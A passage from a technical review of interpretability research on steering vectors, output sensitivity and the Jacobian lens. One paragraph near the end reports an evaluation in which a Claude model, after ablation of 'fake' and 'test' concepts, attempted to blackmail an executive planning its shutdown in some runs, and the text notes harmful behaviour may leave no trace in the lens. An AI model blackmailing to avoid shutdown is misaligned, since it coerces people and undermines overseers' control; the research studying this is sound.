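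- The true vector is sparse. This rules out many alternatives, but it can still leave ties. If the output is h₁ + h₂, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally sparse and equally effective.
- The vector has the same effect in many different settings. Each new setting can rule out more of the null space, as the three prompts did above.

They leave it to future work to find out how well these assumptions hold in real models.

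### What a count of directions can show

Several perpendicular directions can produce the same behaviour even when only one variable controls it, because each can partly overlap with that variable's direction, or later layers can merge directions that were separate. A single direction that works may also combine several variables, as a difference in means can.

Counting directions is more informative if researchers also measure each direction's effect per unit length. Suppose a behaviour's strength is proportional to the projection onto a single direction d. Each direction's effect, as a fraction of d's effect, is then its cosine similarity with d. By the bound above, the squares of these fractions can't add up to more than 1 for perpendicular directions. If three perpendicular directions were each 70% as effective as the most effective direction, the sum would be 3 × 0.7² = 1.47, so the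 behaviour couldn't depend on a single linear variable.

The code vectors fail this test if the original vector was the best direction available. They had to be about 20/7 times as long as the original, so each was about 35% as effective per unit of length, and the squares add up to 800 × 0.35² = 98. One linear variable could explain them only if some other direction were about ten times as effective as the original. Nobody reported finding one, so either several variables are involved or the response isn't linear.

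Differences between two directions also help show whether they represent different variables. Joad and colleagues' directions led to differently worded refusals, so they can't be fully interchangeable, even if they share a variable for whether to refuse. Representational independence is a stronger sign of separate variables. The number of directions found depends partly on how long someone searched, but neither kind of evidence relies on that number. Measuring how sensitive the output is to every direction, averaged over many contexts, also avoids this problem.

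## How many directions does the output depend on at a given moment?

Searching for working directions one at a time, as in the code-vector experiment, doesn't show how many remain. For small pushes, calculus gives the output's sensitivity to every direction at once. Shafran and Geva used this to count the directions that matter at a given activation and to explain why the same push succeeds in one context and fails in another.

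### The sensitivity matrix

Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the scores of the possible next tokens by about Δz = Jv, where J is the Jacobian. But not every change in the scores changes the prediction. For example, adding 1 to every score has no effect, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the". If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising one score by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 shifts the probabilities to about 55% and 45%. The same changes to the scores of two implausible words barely affect the probabilities. In ten models, Xu found that the directions the unembedding amplifies least moved the scores less than random directions did, yet on average they changed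 the prediction several times as much.

The Jacobian of the softmax takes this into account. If p is the list of token probabilities, it is

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The probabilities then change by about FJv.

We can measure the whole change in the prediction with the KL divergence. Writing q for the new probabilities and putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives

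KL(p‖q) = ln(Σ pⱼ exp(Δzⱼ)) − Σ pⱼΔzⱼ

For small changes, the logarithm is about the average of the Δz's plus half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The averages cancel, which leaves half the variance. This variance equals ΔzᵀFΔz, so substituting Δz = Jv gives

KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

In the milk example, the changes of +0.1 and −0.1 have a variance of 0.01, so the KL divergence is about 0.005.

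The eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix G are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the prediction is to a push along its eigenvector. A push of length α changes the prediction by a KL divergence of about α²λ/2. With α = 0.1, that is 0.02 for an eigenvalue of 4 and 0.005 for an eigenvalue of 1.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) use the same matrix. Picozzi compared the KL that the formula predicts for small pushes with the measured KL in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

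### Counting the directions

Suppose G has four nonzero eigenvalues, 4, 4, 1 and 1. All four directions affect the prediction, but two of them account for most of the sensitivity. Effective dimensionality reflects this by calculating

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

which here is 10²/(16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 100/34, or about 2.9. Four equal eigenvalues would give exactly 4.

Shafran and Geva calculated this at five depths in each of four models. The median was 24.8 in Gemma 2 9B, 47.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, 30.1 in Mistral 7B and 23.3 in Qwen2.5 7B, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones. These figures are for a single token position. Earlier positions can also affect the prediction, and each has its own G, so the total number of variables that matter on an input may be higher.

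Part of the concentration comes from the softmax. If "cup" and "glass" are the only plausible words, the prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, so G has one nonzero eigenvalue, however complicated the network is. With k plausible words, G has at most k − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Picozzi could predict much of the sensitivity at the output from the token probabilities and the unembedding alone. For the 8th to 32nd largest eigenvalues in nine models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.15 to 1.23.

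But the softmax can't explain why the count is lower in early layers, since F is the same at every layer for a given prompt. The layers between there and the output must do the rest of the narrowing. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measured this narrowing without the softmax by following small changes from the first layer to the final activation. It used a different count, based on entropy, which would give 3.3 for the four eigenvalues above. The count was about 7 in Llama 3.1 8B, 6 in Gemma 4 E4B and 42 in OLMo 3 7B. In OLMo before training it was about 326, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

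Even when the count is low, the remaining directions can together have a large effect. Picozzi found that the eigenvalues at the output fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank, so the tenth is about a tenth of the first. Picozzi checked this for ranks 2 to 80. If it held for all 4,096 dimensions of a model like Llama, the effective dimensionality would be about 48, close to Shafran and Geva's figure, but the top 48 directions would account for only half of the total sensitivity. The other half would be spread over some 4,000 directions.

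Wang and colleagues could calculate G exactly in GPT-2 small, where its eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within a few hundred directions. Their count of directions was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the count was below 0.2% of the dimensions, or about eight directions. However, they calculated that count using only the 50 directions that their approximation kept, which would miss a long tail of small eigenvalues.

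### Why the same push works in one context and fails in another

A push can change the prediction a great deal without promoting the intended concept. Shafran and Geva represent each concept by a list of words and track the total probability P of those words. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token. To first order, adding v changes P by

rᵀFJv = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

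where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its probability.

They call σ(Jv) the direction's capacity. It equals √(vᵀGv) and measures how strongly a push along v changes the prediction overall. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)) and doesn't depend on the push. It is small when the concept's words are either very unlikely or nearly certain. The correlation is the alignment, which is positive if the push tends to raise the scores of the concept's words relative to other plausible words, and negative if it tends to lower them.

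For example, suppose the capacity is 0.1 and the alignment is 0.5. If the concept's words have a total probability of 50%, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the push adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If their total probability is 1%, the responsiveness is 0.1 and the push adds about 0.5 percentage points. An alignment of −0.5 would subtract the same amounts.

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on 16,000 passages of web text, using difference-in-means directions for 50 concepts. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. When capacity was low and the other two factors were high, the push promoted the concept 84% less than when all three were high. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

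Responsiveness limits what steering can do in any direction. When steering was weak enough to keep the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability it added went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. The same was true of random directions. Steering therefore mostly shifts probability among continuations the context already allows, though this restriction is looser than it sounds, since 2.5% of a 256,000-token vocabulary is 6,400 tokens.

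The product of the three factors also predicts where to steer. Shafran and Geva calculated it for every token position as the model generated text, then steered only at the quarter of positions with the highest values. Compared with steering at randomly chosen positions, this improved a combined score for concept and fluency in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

### The best direction changes with the context

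If about 30 directions matter at a time, we might hope to list them once and reuse the list. Shafran and Geva's next experiment suggests that this won't work. For each concept, they took eight ordinary passages and calculated the direction that promotes the concept most for a given total change in the prediction:

v* ∝ (G + εI)⁻¹JᵀFr

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. The best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular in early layers. They became more alike in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

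Different directions can have the same effect, so Shafran and Geva also tried each context's best direction in the other contexts. In early layers, a direction from another context achieved less than a tenth of the alignment that the context's own best direction did. In later layers, it achieved at most about 40%.

This is evidence that no fixed direction is the best way to promote a concept in every context, but one could still work moderately well in all of them. Like the different refusal directions, the best directions in different contexts could share a component. If each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.2, each direction could have a similarity of about 0.45 with the shared component. A difference in means may work by finding such a component, and *Verbalizable Representations* looks for one by averaging Jacobians over many prompts.

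The word lists probably make the contexts look more different than they are. Each list contains every token that appeared in texts written to express the concept but not in a set of neutral texts, so it can include words that have little to do with the concept. Even a good list for geographic locations might contain both "Paris" and "river". If "Paris" is plausible in one context and "river" in another, the best direction may differ between them only because it has to promote a different word.

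Shafran and Geva's causal probes rely on different contexts sharing some directions. For each concept and layer, they averaged G over many positions in the training texts and kept up to 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They then trained the probes described earlier, which were restricted to the span of these eigenvectors. The median gains in steering were largest in Gemma and Qwen and much smaller in Mistral and Llama.

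These gains are relative to ordinary probes, which are poor at steering. A simple difference in means often did about as well as a causal probe, which makes sense because difference-in-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, while ordinary probes had 38% more.

Wang and colleagues use G to limit side effects instead. Suppose G has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 along two axes, and a concept's score rises equally fast along both. To raise the score by 1, we could add (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of ½(4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25) = 0.625. Adding (0.2, 0.8) raises the score just as much but has a KL divergence of only 0.4, because more of the change is along the axis that affects the prediction less. This method therefore favours insensitive directions, unlike causal probes, which favour sensitive ones because a push of a given length changes the output more.

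The researchers tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". At early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, other steering methods' median disturbance to unrelated words was 1.8 to 3.6 times that of this method. But the method recalculates its direction for each activation, so it doesn't produce a single reusable direction. Picozzi obtained reusable changes by averaging G over a set of reference prompts. These changes carried over to new prompts and disturbed the reference prompts less than changes calculated without G.

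### Following a curve

The best direction can also change from place to place because a single variable can follow a curve. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle. The angle alone identifies the day, but the direction towards the next day turns by about 51° at each step. At Thursday, it is about 154° from the direction at Monday, so a push that moves Monday towards Tuesday would move Thursday away from Friday.

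In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works better along such curves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along the curve.

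On the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. On the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it:

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
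|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight line strayed 2.8 times as far. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, choosing a path through the normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activation paths they found were closer to the fitted curves than to straight lines. For days, the curve accounted for 77% of the path's shape and a straight line for 42%. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

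In another test, the researchers assigned an arbitrary word to each point on a 5 × 5 grid and had the model read a long sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. They then fitted a surface with two coordinates. Changing one coordinate moved the model's predictions sideways across the grid, at about the same height.

The directions can therefore change with context even if there are only a few variables, provided that the variables follow curves. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks whose answers have a known order, and they grouped activations by answer. Layer 28 is also close to the output, so the curve for days may partly reflect the scores of the seven day names. Nobody has shown that the directions in Shafran and Geva's experiments vary because the underlying variables follow curves like these.

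### What a small push can miss

G describes the slope at one activation, which can be a poor guide to what happens further away. Network C, the invented network that counts ones, is an extreme case. When every input is 0, small pushes have no effect, so G is zero and the effective dimensionality is undefined, but a large enough push has a strong effect.

Language models show a milder version of this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that activations after the first layer fall into regions where small changes barely affect the output, except near the boundaries, where they can affect it a lot. The boundaries seem to separate different meanings, and they sharpen with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that activations resist small changes more in some directions than in others. A variable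 that switches a behaviour on at a boundary could therefore look unimportant when tested in the middle of a region.

Shafran and Geva did check larger pushes, and predicted and observed KL agreed closely at strengths from 0.3 to 128. But they pushed along random directions, which may be less likely than a well-chosen direction to lead across a boundary.

The measurements also stop at most 16 tokens after the push, and the effects shrank with distance. A variable that determines how a long answer ends might hardly change the next few words. All four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the count may differ in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

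### Sloppy models

Scientists in other fields have long known of models with many parameters whose predictions depend on only a few combinations of them, and they call these models sloppy. They also call the combinations that hardly matter sloppy, and the ones that matter stiff. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) gives examples from biochemistry, including models of growth signals and of the body clock. The matrix that plays the role of G in these models measures sensitivity to parameters instead of activations. Its eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million, so some combinations have over a thousand times as much effect as others. Fitting a plane to data isn't sloppy, because its parameters all matter about equally.

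Every model examined in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* was sloppy, and the important directions usually mixed many parameters. Varying one parameter at a time could miss these directions, just as ablating single units misses the important direction in network B.

According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear boundary between stiff and sloppy. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the effective dimensionality is about 3, whether there are 20 parameters or 20 million. This helps explain why simple theories can describe complicated systems, a point that *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) develops.

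Neural networks are sloppy too, in that most combinations of their weights barely affect their predictions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) links this to the data, since images, text and sounds also vary much more along some directions than others. But sloppiness concerns weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. In a sloppy model, the same few combinations of parameters determine the predictions for a whole set of experiments. Shafran and Geva studied activations, which change with the input. They found that only a few directions matter at each activation, but that these directions differ between contexts.

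These differences can add up quickly. If every context depended on 25 directions and no two contexts shared any, about 90 contexts would use up all 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* estimates that about 1,990 of them matter at one layer of that model over 200 varied prompts. The estimate extrapolates a curve fitted to counts of SAE features and is very uncertain, with a range of 545 to 5,130. A participation ratio calculated from the same features' estimated effects gives about 280. That is still roughly ten times Shafran and Geva's typical count for one activation, though the models and methods differ.

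There is good evidence that few directions matter on any one input, at least for the effect of small pushes at one position on the next few words. The evidence also suggests that no fixed direction is best for controlling a single behaviour in every context, though a shared component or a curved variable could still control it. For the whole network, the pooled estimates suggest hundreds of directions or more.

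## Is there a small set of variables that models reason with?

Even if the best direction for promoting a concept changes with context, a model could still store intermediate results along fixed directions, where many later steps can use them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They computed a direction for each token in a model's vocabulary and defined the J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

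### How the Jacobian lens works

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a Jacobian that links two residual-stream vectors. One is at layer ℓ and token position t, and the other is at the final layer and the same or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions in 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and treat the result as if it were the final activation:

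readout = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each row of U·J(ℓ) is the direction for one token, called its J-lens vector. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives an older method, the logit lens, which works well only in late layers.

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Suppose pushing along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every context, while pushing along another raises it by 3 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. On a single prompt, the second direction looks six times as important. But its average effect is zero, so only the first contributes to the vector for "spider".

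Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out exactly what the averaging favours. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J(ℓ)v‖ = a × p × c

where a is the average size of the effect of a push along v, p measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both p and c lie between 0 and 1. A direction with a = 4, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2 scores 0.4, while a weaker but steadier one with a = 1 and p = c = 0.9 scores 0.81. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, this formula mostly predicted the order in which the lens ranked the hidden variables.

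Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian on any single prompt, and show examples in four open language models. The readout therefore doesn't prove that a model is using a word on a particular prompt.

### A few directions at a time, from a very long list

The J-space at a layer contains every activation that is a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with non-negative weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses the same method and also limits k to 25.

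The J-space isn't a subspace, because the sum of two points in it can lie outside it. For example, if there are three directions in a plane, 120° apart, and k = 1, the J-space is three rays. Adding a point on one ray to a point on another gives a point between them, which is on none of the rays. With k = 2, the J-space would cover the whole plane.

A real model has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and these vectors may together span the residual stream, so we can't isolate the J-space by projecting activations onto a fixed set of axes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹² ways to choose 25 vectors, and each choice gives a different cone.

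Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are in use by rebuilding activations from more and more of them until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The median number was about 25 through the middle of the network and close to zero in the first third. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions explained.

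The top 25 vectors in the readout can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two in the same layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all 80 animal names appeared in the readout after the model had read the first few, including names it hadn't reached yet. The vectors seemed to represent "animals" together, and they faded from the readout within a few words after the list switched to colours.

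### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout at middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant" by swapping the amounts of the two words' J-lens vectors, v and w, in the activation. Because these vectors usually overlap, the amounts are the numbers a and b that bring av + bw closest to the activation, rather than separate projections onto v and w. If a = 4 and b = 1, the swap subtracts 3v and adds 3w. When the researchers did this at every token position, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

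Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answers directly. Similar swaps on other prompts also took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap worked without any reasoning about ants, because the vector for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

Edits can change planned words too. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended the next line with "the coming fight". Replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" gave "the morning light" instead, so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout reached 21, then 42, then 49.

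One experiment used 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Swapping that step for a random alternative produced the answer that follows from the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 10% to 15% of the variance.

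| What the researchers swapped, on 90 questions | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Plain J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

Holding the J-space fixed means resetting the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors to their values in the original run. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. However, the reset also keeps the original concept strongly present, which pushes the model towards its original answer and may account for some of the drop.

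The difference was larger when the model only had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder.

### One concept, many uses

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one edit could change several kinds of answer. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

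Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the swap could have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. This is a little too strong, because the researchers made the swap at every position and over a band of layers, which could change several copies at once if each had some component along the same J-lens vector. Even then, someone could control the copies together through that shared direction.

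The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. Of 192 swaps, 76 (40%) succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector, so the model may have been using some other representation of it.

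The network's weights also suggest that it uses J-lens vectors widely. MLPs in the middle layers amplified these vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but barely amplified the output directions of single neurons. A few attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. In one experiment, the researchers added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read a question, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model named the word in 54% of trials normally, but in only 9% after they ablated the 1% of heads that copied these vectors best.

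### What runs without the J-space

Much of what a model does seems not to depend on these vectors at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, then swapped the name of the language for another in the J-space. When the passage was in Spanish and the swap put "French" in its place, the effects depended on the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
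|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. The model still detected it, although the swap should have made the surrounding text look French too. Results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" was equally visible in the readout whether or not the task depended on it, so the researchers couldn't have predicted from the readout alone which answers the swap would change.

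The model must still represent the language in some other way to write in it. Srivastav's language axis could switch the language that small models wrote in, which shows that such a representation can also be steerable, though it need not lie along the vector for the language's name.

Whether line lengths appeared in the readout depended on the task. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and a swap replacing any number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently had the count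 in every case, but it put the count into the J-space only when it had to report it or use it in a further step.

Grammar followed the same pattern. One passage called for an adjective as the next word, and the model supplied one without "adjective" appearing in the readout. "Adjective" appeared only when the model was asked what part of speech would come next.

As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a model may therefore be able to carry out a well-practised behaviour, including a harmful one, without any trace in the J-space.

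### Removing the strongest vectors

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the J-space more broadly. They projected out the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a band of middle layers. They kept the vectors for any token among the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid simply deleting the answer. They made the ablation heavier by covering more layers.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unstated step, but disturbed the prediction of ordinary text much less. Across fourteen tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as usual on multiple-choice exams, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on decoding ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, questions with an unstated step, translation and writing sonnets.

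The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, but trivia questions usually need only one act of recall. The tasks also differ in another way, since the model could choose from a few given options or copy from the prompt in the five that survived, while most of the others required it to come up with new content. The ablation spared only words that were likely to come next, so it may have deleted content the model was going to need a few words later. The swaps are better evidence of reasoning because each changes one concept and should lead to a particular new answer.

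Mathematics problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 silently, a model must hold 21 and then 42 in its activations. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can read the 21 from the text at the next step, so each step requires little silent reasoning. The protection comes from replacing an internal variable with a written one, so it should disappear if the model leaves important steps unwritten.

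Models don't seem to need written steps to reach some answers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 4B to reason step by step and looked at the questions it got right. The J-lens already ranked the final answer first at some position in the prompt for 92% of simple factual questions and 43% of those that combined two facts. This happened for only 5% of puzzles about putting objects in order, so the model probably needed to write out the steps for those. The researchers didn't edit these early answers, so we don't know whether the model used them.

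More selective ablation can change safety-relevant behaviour. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its decision not to blackmail therefore depended on these vectors in only a few runs.

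Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, thinks this result is hard to interpret because ablating the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake". Not writing that the scenario is fake could itself change what the model does next. His comments appear in a set of invited commentaries, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

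### Does the method select directions that are bound to matter?

The J-lens chooses directions by their effect on the output, so their large effects may be unsurprising. In the same commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible AI consciousness, note that this selection method could explain why so many parts of the network respond to J-lens vectors. The vectors might each work through a different mechanism and have little in common besides how researchers found them.

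The objection is weaker against the swaps. The lens selects the "ant" vector because it makes the model more likely to say "ant", but that procedure doesn't require the vector to make the model answer "6". Experiments on Gemma also show that a J-lens vector isn't just an early version of a word's score. Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last position of a prompt towards a word. Unembedding directions reliably made the model say the word from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while J-lens vectors did so reliably only from layers 22 to 30 of the model's 34. Yet at layer 20, swapping one country for another at the country's own position changed which capital the model named in 73% of cases with J-lens vectors, compared with 2% with unembedding directions.

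The objection is stronger against the comparison between the J-space part and the remainder. The remainder excludes directions chosen for their large effects, so we should expect it to have less effect. A stricter control would use directions that affect the later layers just as strongly but don't correspond to words.

The lens also extrapolates, because it applies an average Jacobian to a whole activation rather than to a small change. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate over a smaller range where the network's response curves sharply. The readouts therefore aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but this doesn't undermine the swaps, because they run the real later layers.

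### Concepts the lens misses

Each J-lens vector stands for one token, but many concepts take several tokens to write. "Sheepdog" may have no vector, while "dog" and "Dog" each have one. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a limitation of the lens and don't think the J-space exactly matches the model's working variables. In some layers, MLPs amplified certain sparse autoencoder features even more strongly than they amplified J-lens vectors, which suggests that those features are closer to the model's working variables.

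The variables the lens can find therefore depend on the model's vocabulary. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, applied it to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens. According to the commentaries, phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readout on ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry that could be prose. Steering away from these phrases made the model less likely to recognise puns, but ablating their vectors had little effect, and the result is preliminary. Models without such tokens may have the same variable, but the lens couldn't show it.

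Even single words can be hard to control. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma four kinds of question. In each, they swapped the word in question for another along J-lens vectors, or copied in the whole activation from a prompt that contained the other word:

| Task | J-lens swap | Random change of the same size | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
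| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

For opposites and translation, copying the activation usually changed the answer, so the activation contained what the later steps needed. The J-lens vectors did not capture it, possibly because they are averaged over contexts. A country's name has much the same effect wherever it appears, but "flat" has 24 dictionary senses, and its effects vary with the sense. Words with more senses did rank lower in the readout at their own positions. The surrounding text settled a word's meaning only around layer 16, which left few layers before later positions had copied what they needed.

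The effect of a swap also depends on its position in the prompt. When Gemma was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" appeared in its readout both at "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Swapping the state at the city's position made Gemma answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 cases. The same kind of swap at the last word worked at most 8% of the time. Gemma apparently worked out the capital from "Texas" at the city's position, and the later "Texas" had little effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues usually made their swaps at every position at once, so their success rates don't show which position mattered.

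### Does it hold in other models?

The original experiments were all on Anthropic's Claude models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. In the commentaries, Nanda reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over 25 prompts. The experiments on translation and misspelled words worked. Swaps only weakly affected the model's reports of what it was thinking of. The rhyming and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was less capable.

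In Qwen, on questions with an unstated step, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept. This fits a simpler explanation in which the model combines a general "French" direction with one for "capital city", rather than going from champagne to France to Paris. Swapping France for another country would then partly swap the capitals too. Nanda suspects that Qwen's questions were too easy, and he finds the explanation unlikely for Claude because the intermediate swap was more effective than the answer swap at the relevant layers. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared form and considers the J-lens a rough but useful way to find them.

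Gemma's results also depend on the question. In the readout at the last word, the state usually appeared before the capital for cities in the United States. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, as if the model had memorised the link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer to the new country's capital in 98% of cases. The readout order and the swap can therefore suggest different things about how a model reached its answer.

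*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, August 2026) proposed a better way to compute the lens. Errors build up as the Jacobian passes back through many layers, so the R-lens treats some nonlinear steps, such as the rescaling, as multiplication by a constant. The method for switching on tasks with 64 neurons used a similar trick.

The R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models.

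Blank and colleagues then took 30 questions and ablated the directions for the intermediate concepts. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens ones. The vectors Gurnee and colleagues used are therefore probably approximations to the directions that matter most, and better vectors might make some of the failed swaps succeed.

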